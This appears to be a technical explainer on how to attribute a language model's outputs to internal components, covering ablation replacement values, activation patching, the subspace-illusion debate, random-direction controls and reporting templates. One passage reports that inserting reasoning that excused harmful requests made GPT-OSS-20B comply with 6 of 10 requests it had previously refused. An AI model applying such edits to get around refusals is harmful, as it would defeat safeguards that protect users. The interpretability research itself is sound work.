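| Zero | Everything the component writes, including its constant part | Nothing |
| Average | Whatever varies across the reference prompts | Whatever those prompts have in common |
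| Resampled output | Information specific to this prompt | Information from another prompt |

Suppose a head contributes 5 logits on this prompt, 3 on average and −1 on some other prompt. With later components held fixed, replacing its contribution with zero lowers the output by 5 logits, replacing it with the average lowers the output by 2, and replacing it with the value from the other prompt lowers the output by 6. The first two results differ by 3 logits because replacing with the average leaves the head's constant contribution in place.

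Single resampled values are noisy, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 for each prompt. Averaged over enough prompts, replacing the head's output with resampled values has the same direct effect as replacing it with its average, here a drop of 2. The total effects can still differ. If a later component responds only when the head writes more than 4 logits, some resampled outputs will trigger it, but the average of 3 never will.

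The information an average removes depends on the reference prompts. Sentences in the name task all repeat a name, and averaging over them would have kept that information, so Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They also averaged separately for each sentence template, because the same position can hold a noun in one template and a verb in another.

Replacing a component's output with zeros usually takes the network furthest from its normal state. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* compared zeros, averages and resampled outputs for one head in Pythia-160M, using the 2 percent of tokens where the head had its largest direct effects. The norm of the final residual stream fell on all of these tokens with zeros, on 99 percent with averages and on 91 percent with resampled outputs. The paper recommends avoiding zeros or freezing the norm during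 the test.

The choice of replacement value matters less when a researcher removes a few components with large contributions. In Oskin's removal tests, the share of predictions that changed differed by at most seven percentage points across the three replacements, presumably because a large contribution disappears whichever value replaces it. The choice matters more when a researcher keeps a small set of components and replaces everything else, because thousands of replacement values affect the result.

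This problem arose when Gao and Gao tested their circuit with averages over ordinary text. Those averages were 2.5 times further from the heads' own outputs than averages over the task's prompts were. Even with the task's prompts, mixing prompts with different label pairs changed the result by up to a nat.

When they later kept 189 heads and replaced the outputs of the rest with outputs from matched prompts, the lead exceeded the intact model's by 0.89 nats for symbol-like labels and 1.26 for rare words. Many of the late heads they had replaced worked against the answer. Preserved performance above 100 percent can therefore mean that the removed part was opposing the answer.

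### Carrying an answer, losing it and producing it

Oskin reports that in his main model, 53 components carry 90 percent of the net contribution to a typical prediction. Removing 13 components changes the predicted token, and 8 are enough to produce the original one.

Oskin got the figure of thirteen by removing components in order of their direct contribution until the model's prediction changed. Thirteen is the median number this took. Removing the same number of random components changed at most 5 percent of predictions. Direct contributions are therefore a good guide to which components to remove, even though they overstate how far the logit will fall. But "cannot lose" applies to the thirteen as a group. The test doesn't show that each one is necessary, or rule out that removing a smaller set, chosen another way, would also change the prediction. Some predictions never changed, however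 many components Oskin removed in this order.

The eight come from the opposite test. Oskin kept a set of components at the position of the prediction, zeroed all the others there, and made the kept components recompute their outputs from what remained. He started with the set found by the removal test. If some of its members no longer produced their normal outputs, he added the components that supplied their input. Once the set produced the right token, he removed every member that wasn't needed to produce it.

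He tried this on 150 predictions. In 12 percent of them, the current token's embedding alone produced the right answer, so he set these aside. The search found a working set for 115 predictions, with a median size of eight components. The eight components with the largest direct contributions produced the right token in only 7 percent of cases, and eight random components never did. The top contributors probably fail because the test also zeroes the components they depend on. Direct shares don't identify those dependencies because they measure only what each component itself adds to the output.

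Fewer factors are needed to produce an answer than must be removed to lose it, because the two tests change different things. Zeroing the rest of the position also removes the support for rival tokens, so the kept set passes if the right token is ahead by any amount, even if its original logit isn't restored.

The working sets are also not unique. Oskin repeated the search from random starting sets and found sets of about the same size. On average, two sets shared 31 percent of the components that appeared in either, and a fifth of the pairs shared none. This is good evidence of redundancy, and it means that a component isn't essential just because it belongs to one such set.

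Other positions in the sentence ran normally throughout, so the attention channels in the set could still read everything the model had computed there. Eight components are enough at one position when the other positions are left intact. The result doesn't seem to depend heavily on setting the remaining components to zero. With a simpler search, Oskin found a median of 16 components when he zeroed the rest and 18 when he replaced their output with a fixed linear prediction of what each layer normally adds.

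### A case in which the share and the removal agree

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained small language models and tracked whether they followed a pronoun rule. After "Sue cried because", the model should prefer "she" to "he". Models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, learned the rule and kept it, while models trained on web text learned it and then lost it later in the same training run.

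The models had four layers with two heads each. At the point in training where the preference for the right pronoun was strongest, Li and Sreedhar measured the largest head's share of the absolute total for all eight heads. They then zeroed that head's output at every position. The last column below is a new calculation from their results.

| Training text | Largest head's share | Preference for "she" (nats) | Change after removal | Preference removed |
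|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, run 1 | 85% | 20.5 | −20.3 | 99% |
| TinyStories, run 2 | 90% | 22.3 | −22.3 | 100% |
| TinyStories, run 3 | 77% | 13.8 | −7.7 | 56% |
| Web text, run 1 | 52% | 1.5 | −2.0 | 136% |
| Web text, run 2 | 31% | 1.9 | −0.1 | 4% |
| Web text, run 3 | 33% | 1.1 | −0.8 | 71% |

In two of the three runs where the rule survived, a head with nearly all the credit was necessary for nearly all the preference. In the third, removing a head with a 77 percent share left almost half the preference in place. Shares and removal results agreed more closely at the end of training, when the shares were 75, 85 and 81 percent and removal reduced the preference by 99, 113 and 76 percent, respectively.

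The agreement is probably partly due to the head's position. In all three TinyStories runs, the head was in the last layer with only one MLP after it, so few components could compensate for its removal. In two of the web-text runs, the largest head was in the second layer, and two heads with almost the same share (31 and 33 percent) had very different effects when removed.

The share counted only attention heads, so even the close matches don't mean that it measured the whole output correctly. The MLPs also made large contributions, which partly cancelled those of attention. Li and Sreedhar ran this analysis after they knew their main results, and they describe it as exploratory.

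### The last writer and the source

Direct attribution credits the last component to write the answer, while patching can credit any component that the information passed through.

In Gao and Gao's circuit, the heads in layers 21 to 29 of Qwen3-4B directly write only 27 percent of the 1.33-nat change when the correct label flips. Attention in the last six layers writes 1.12 nats, and the late MLPs reduce the change by 0.25. To trace the source, the researchers replaced the sentence to be labelled with one from the other class, which produced a change of the same size. They then copied only the attention outputs of layers 21 to 29 from the new prompt into the original run. This reproduced 1.10 nats, so these layers are the source of 83 percent of the change.

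Measuring earlier heads changes the credit again. Two heads in layers 22 and 23 compute the class of the new sentence, and patching these alone reproduced 0.53 nats, or 40 percent. Nearly all of that effect came from changing where later heads attended, since only 0.04 nats remained when the researchers kept the later heads' queries at their original values.

These percentages can't be added because they count the same information at each stage it passes through. In the relay at the start of this section, removing either head removes all 4 logits, so the two heads together get credit for 8 logits of an output of 4. Tracing back far enough always gives 100 percent, since the prompt determines everything the network does. Gao and Gao confirmed this for the label words. They copied the label words' keys and values at every layer from a prompt with the labels swapped, and this reproduced the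 whole effect of the swap, as it must in any transformer. They treated this as a check on their code, not a finding about the model.

A researcher can connect the two kinds of credit by blocking one route at a time. Gao and Gao did this for the patch of twenty reader heads that changed the lead by 1.08 nats. The change fell to 0.81 nats when they kept the inputs to attention in the last six layers at their original values, and to 0.39 when they also did this for the inputs to the MLPs in those layers. About a quarter of the effect therefore passed through late attention heads, 39 percent through late MLPs, and 36 percent directly to the logits.

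The division was similar in SmolLM3-3B. In Llama-3.2-3B, blocking the late layers did not reduce the readers' effect at all, so information in that model seems to reach the output without a late relay. Two models can therefore rely on the same kind of source but have quite different last writers.

### Which question each measure answers

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Direct share | Which components wrote this output when the network ran normally? |
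| Removing one component | How much does the output change without its information, once the others have responded? |
| Removing a group | Does the output depend on these components together, even if some can replace others? |
| Keeping a set and replacing the rest | Can these components produce the answer against a stated background? |
| Patching from a contrasting prompt | How much of the difference between two prompts passes through this place? |

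The name mover heads in GPT-2 small have the largest positive direct effects, but removing them reduces the logit difference by only 5 percent. Both results are correct, because these heads normally write the answer and other heads can write it when the name movers are removed.

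## How can a share be tested before it is read as mechanism?

The name movers show that a correctly calculated share can still mislead about what a network depends on. Researchers can catch many such errors with checks that take little effort compared with the original experiment. It makes sense to run the simplest checks first, because if a split fails one, the results of later checks are hard to interpret.

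### Checking the sum

A researcher can add up the contributions and divide the sum by the model's actual output. The ratio should be close to 1. A ratio well above 1 is as bad as one well below it, as the threefold overshoot in OLMo-3 showed. Even a ratio of 1 doesn't show that the split between factors is right, because moving a constant from one factor to another leaves the sum unchanged.

When a split has a remainder, the researcher also needs to know whether the remainder matters. Makelov and colleagues replace an activation $a$ with its reconstruction $\hat a$, the sum of the named parts, and measure how well the model still does the task. They then do the reverse and replace the activation with

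$$\mathbb{E}[\hat a] + (a - \hat a)$$

which keeps the remainder but swaps the named parts for their average. If the named parts carry everything the task needs, this should do as much damage as replacing the whole activation with its average. Their supervised vectors for the two names and their order scored highly on both tests. The size of a remainder is a poor substitute for such tests, since a remainder with 5 percent of an activation's squared length could still carry the information that decides the answer.

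### Known factors and random directions

A low score can mean that a factor is absent or that the method can't detect it. To tell these apart, researchers compare the score with a positive control, a factor they already know is present, and with a null, the range of scores for random directions.

In his calibration note of September 2026, Reblitz-Richardson describes a case in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct where this comparison prevented a false conclusion. He tested whether directions such as the one that separates refusing from complying lie within a three-dimensional subspace for moral content, scoring each direction by the fraction of its length inside that subspace. As positive controls he used moral directions, leaving each one out of the subspace when he scored it. At the token where the model decides whether to refuse, these controls scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random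 directions, which was 0.557. The method could not detect moral content even in directions that had it, so a low score for the refusal direction would not have shown that it lacked moral content.

The activations at that token vary in very few directions. Reblitz-Richardson measures this with the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the activations' principal directions. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, so those three directions count as two. The ratio at the refusal token was 14.7. In a space of 14.7 equally used dimensions, a random direction typically has about $\sqrt{3/14.7}$ = 45 percent of its length in any given three-dimensional subspace, compared with 6 percent in a space of 768. The moral directions scored about as high as a typical random one.

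A null built from random directions can also fail when one dimension dominates the variance. In Qwen2.5-7B, one dimension accounted for 59 percent of the variance in the residual stream. Random directions drawn to match the activations nearly all pointed along it, and their 95th percentile score was 0.92, which left almost no room for a real factor to score higher. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance raised the participation ratio, a measure of how many dimensions the variance is spread across, from 1 to 39.

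Interventions need the same comparison. Adding a harmfulness direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct appeared to flip 23 percent of its replies between refusing and complying. Reblitz-Richardson later repeated the test alongside 20 random directions of the same length. This time the harmfulness direction flipped no replies, while the 95th percentile of the flip rate for the random directions was 61 or 83 percent, depending on the length of the directions added.

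His note reduces these lessons to four rules:

1. Calibrate the method on cases with a known answer.
2. If a result looks chaotic, check a second outcome that the same intervention should change. Patching in different content changed Llama's refusals in inconsistent directions but changed its moral judgments consistently, so the patch itself worked. The model already refused 83 to 100 percent of the time on these prompts, which left little room for movement.
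3. Calculate the smallest effect the experiment could detect before running it. One planned comparison had an interval from −2.3 to 4.9, and no practical number of prompts would have narrowed it enough.
4. State the layer of the measurement relative to the layer where the model settles its decision. One difference between Llama and OLMo was 1.03 at layer 16 but only 0.26 at layer 12, because Llama had already settled its decision by layer 16.

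The third rule applies directly to shares, because a reported share of 3 percent means little if the experiment couldn't have detected a share below 5 percent. Reblitz-Richardson saw each failure in only one or two of his four models, and he has no estimate of how many failures the rules missed.

### Other denominators and reference values

Position's share of the name-task output ranged from 70 to 128 percent across the earlier calculations, but position ranked above the token in all of them. The ranking is therefore a safer conclusion than any of the percentages.

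Trying other denominators is a weak test of a ranking, however, because dividing every contribution by the same positive number can't change their order. Changing the reference values is a harder test. The comparison least favourable to position would invert the token signal, which removes 1.78 logits, but only randomise the position signal. Inverting the position signal removes 4.54 logits. The experiment didn't randomise it, but if randomising had half the effect of inverting, position would still lead by 2.27 to 1.78, a share of 56 percent. The ranking would reverse if randomising had less than 39 percent of the effect of inverting (1.78 / 4.54).

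Different methods can also produce different rankings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among a model's input features, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Agreement between methods is reassuring, but methods that use the same prompts or reference values can share a mistake.

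### Predicting a held-out combination

A split into factors implies a prediction for combinations that the researcher didn't use to calculate it. The name-task table can serve as a test:

| Token signal | Position original | Position inverted | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 | 4.54 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 | 4.41 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 | 4.93 |

Suppose nobody had measured the cell with both signals inverted. Under an additive rule, each signal makes a fixed contribution, so inverting position should lower the logit difference by the same amount in every row. The drop averages 4.475 in the other two rows. Subtracting this from 1.77 predicts −2.705, and the measured value is −3.16. The rule correctly predicts that the wrong name gets the higher logit, but it is off by 0.455 logits, or 13 percent of the original logit difference.

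We can compare that error with the error of a rule that ignores the token signal and uses only position. This rule predicts −1.475, the average of the other two values in the column, and misses by 1.685. When we hold out each of the six cells in turn, the average error is 0.30 logits for the additive rule and 1.04 for the position-only rule. The token signal therefore improves the predictions overall, although it makes them slightly worse for the two cells with random names.

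The additive rule has an average error of 0.10 logits when fitted to all six cells, a third of the held-out error. It has four adjustable numbers for six measurements, so a close fit is partly guaranteed. Position's share of the two inversion effects is more stable, staying between 67 and 72 percent whichever cell we leave out.

A good prediction supports a model that adds the two signals, but it doesn't favour one way of calculating the percentage over another. Fitting the rule on some sentence templates and predicting the results for others would be a harder test.

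### Editing one factor at a time

If the network keeps two factors separate, a researcher should be able to change one without changing the other. A table with a row for each edited factor and a column for each measured factor can show whether this is possible. If editing the token changes the token measurement by 2.0 and the position measurement by 0.1, the edit is fairly specific. If it changes the position measurement by 1.5, some of the credit given to the token probably belongs to position. The table should also list how much of the activation each edit replaced, because replacing the whole activation would change any factor.

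An edit can move the intended measurement and also move unrelated ones just as far. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that excused a harmful request. The activations moved steadily toward compliance along the refusal direction, but they moved as far along about one in five random directions. He therefore relies only on the replies, in which the model complied with 6 of 10 requests it had previously refused.

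The label given to a factor needs its own test. For a learned feature, Makelov and colleagues calculate precision, the fraction of prompts activating the feature that have the labeled property, and recall, the fraction of prompts with that property that activate the feature. High values mean that the label fits those prompts. But two labels that are true of the same prompts, such as the two for the order of the names, would get identical scores.

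### The subspace illusion

An edit can have exactly the expected effect and still work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. It can arise when researchers patch one direction of an activation instead of the whole activation. For a direction $v$ of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B changes B's activation to

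$$a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\, v$$

Their example is a network that outputs whatever number $x$ it receives. Its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

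Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying the entire hidden vector would give the same output, so the direction appears to carry the input even though it doesn't include the third unit. The patch uses the difference in the first unit to activate the second, which never happens on a normal input.

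The researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 small's layer 8 MLP, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train a direction so that patching it changes the answer as if the two names had swapped places. They then removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. This matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so it maps at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. For comparison, they repeated the experiment in the residual stream after layer 8, this time removing the part that has no effect on the name movers' queries.

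| What they patched | Fall in logit difference, MLP | Fall in logit difference, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Learned direction without the ignored part | 14% | 128% |

At 100 percent, the model on average no longer prefers the correct name. The three results for the residual stream are similar, as expected if the direction carries the position signal. In the MLP, the learned direction has a large effect only when the ignored part is included, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the correct answer. Reporting 47 percent as the MLP's share of the position signal would credit the MLP with something it doesn't do when the network runs normally.

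The learned direction also worked on sentences with different names, objects, places and templates, so testing on new prompts didn't expose the problem. A better control was to replace the MLP's weights with random matrices. DAS then found a direction with an even stronger effect, which shows that it can find an effective direction even where training has left no mechanism. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where the information can't bypass the patch to reach later layers, and using evidence beyond the change in output.

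### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". Their measurements were similar to those of Makelov et al., but they disagree about what such results mean. Patching the learned direction changed the predicted name about 70 percent of the time in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP.

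Wu and colleagues argue that a genuine direction can fail if the part that later layers ignore is removed. Activations naturally vary in ways those layers ignore, so a real representation will usually include some of that variation. In the three-unit network, everyone accepts that (0, 0, 1) carries the signal, and the part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along this part gives 1.8 instead of 5, only 20 percent of the intended change.

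That result depends on leaving the shortened vector at a length of 0.45. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling it to length 1 to weaken the effect further, but here rescaling makes the hidden vector (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output 5, the full effect. The illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because a network with one output has only one direction that affects it. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40 percent of the effect, more than the genuine one. So the test can't identify the genuine direction in this network either way, which supports Wu and colleagues' warning against relying on it alone. The MLP in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, so its 14 percent result doesn't have this problem.

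They also object to measuring success by the percentage fall in the logit difference. If there are only two possible names and a patch lowers the probability of the correct one from 50.5 to 50.25 percent, the logit difference falls by half although the model's behaviour hardly changes. They take a change in 4 percent of predictions to mean that nothing was found in the MLP. The original paper argues that several components often share a signal, so a component matters if patching it consistently removes half the preference, even if that alone seldom changes the answer. Reporting both the percentage fall and the number of changed answers would avoid much of this disagreement, because they measure different things.

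Researchers still dispute whether the MLP direction is an artefact of the intervention or part of the network's hidden causal structure. It could be part of that structure if the MLP contains two real position signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely because, by their argument, such a direction should exist in almost every MLP between two components that communicate, whether or not the MLP takes part in the task. The two sides overlap, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

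Researchers have also not settled how often this happens in practice, and later work has concentrated on detecting it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags patched activations that are unusually far from those in normal runs. It treats a flagged patch as suspect if its effect is at least 10 percent of the original difference between the two runs. This can only be a warning, because a valid patch may also be unusual and have a large effect. Checking the length of the edit would not be enough, because a patch along one direction is never longer than the natural difference between the two activations (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026). *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides cases where the misleading interventions are known, so researchers can use them to score such detectors.

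The safest way to report a share is to give the effect of patching the whole component beside the effect of the direction. Readers can then see the gap between −8 and 47 percent, whatever they call it.

### When a percentage is sound

A percentage is a fair summary when four conditions hold. The name-task measurements meet three of them, but we can't tell from the published averages whether they meet the fourth.

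| Condition | Why it matters | Name task |
|---|---|---|
| The effects nearly add | The order of the changes then has little influence | Interaction of −0.39 in a total change of 6.71 logits, or 6% |
| The factors have matched reference values | One factor isn't made wrong while another is only made irrelevant | Yes, if both signals are inverted |
| Contributions seldom cancel | The net, positive and absolute totals then nearly agree | Yes, both signals favour the correct name in the original sentences |
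| The mix is stable across inputs | The average then describes a typical input | Unknown |

On this evidence, inverting position has about 2.4 times the average effect of inverting the token in these sentences, or 71 percent of the two effects combined. Calling GPT-2 small "71 percent positional" would extend the result to other sentences and other parts of the network, which the experiment didn't test.

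### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that divide a prediction among input features:

- **The question:** the model and the score being explained, what counts as a feature, and the reference value.
- **The method:** what replaces an absent feature, which path or combinations the calculation uses, which axioms it satisfies, and how large the approximation error is.
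- **The evidence:** a sanity check such as randomising the model's weights, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known failure modes that apply.

One of their two sample reports, on a credit-risk model, states that income and the ratio of debt to income are correlated at 0.71 and that the method gives too little credit to their joint effect. The checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard, and it excludes mechanistic interpretability. Most of its items carry over, but a study of a transformer's internal factors also needs to state where it intervened, whether it measured direct or total effects, and how large the interactions were. A short template could look like this:

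| Entry | Name-task example |
|---|---|
| Output divided | Logit of the correct name minus logit of the repeated name, averaged over sentences |
| Factors and location | Token and position signals in the output of four S-inhibition heads |
| Reference value | Inverted signal for both |
| Type of effect | Total, with later components recomputed |
| Effects in logits | Position 4.54 to 4.93, token 1.78 to 2.17 |
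| Interaction | −0.39 |
| Share and total | Position 71% of 6.71, averaged over both orders |
| Held-out error | 0.30 logits on average |
| Random-direction control | Not reported |
| Variation between sentences | Not reported |

If any of the four conditions fails, the table of effects should replace the percentage. In the three invented networks below, the amounts are in logits and the Shapley value gives factors A and B half the credit each:

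| Network | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Loss if A is removed from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The factors add | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A report of "50 percent each" would hide the difference between losing the whole output and losing none of it, because readers can't recover the original numbers from a share. With two factors, the full table needs only four numbers, and readers can use them to calculate whichever share they want.
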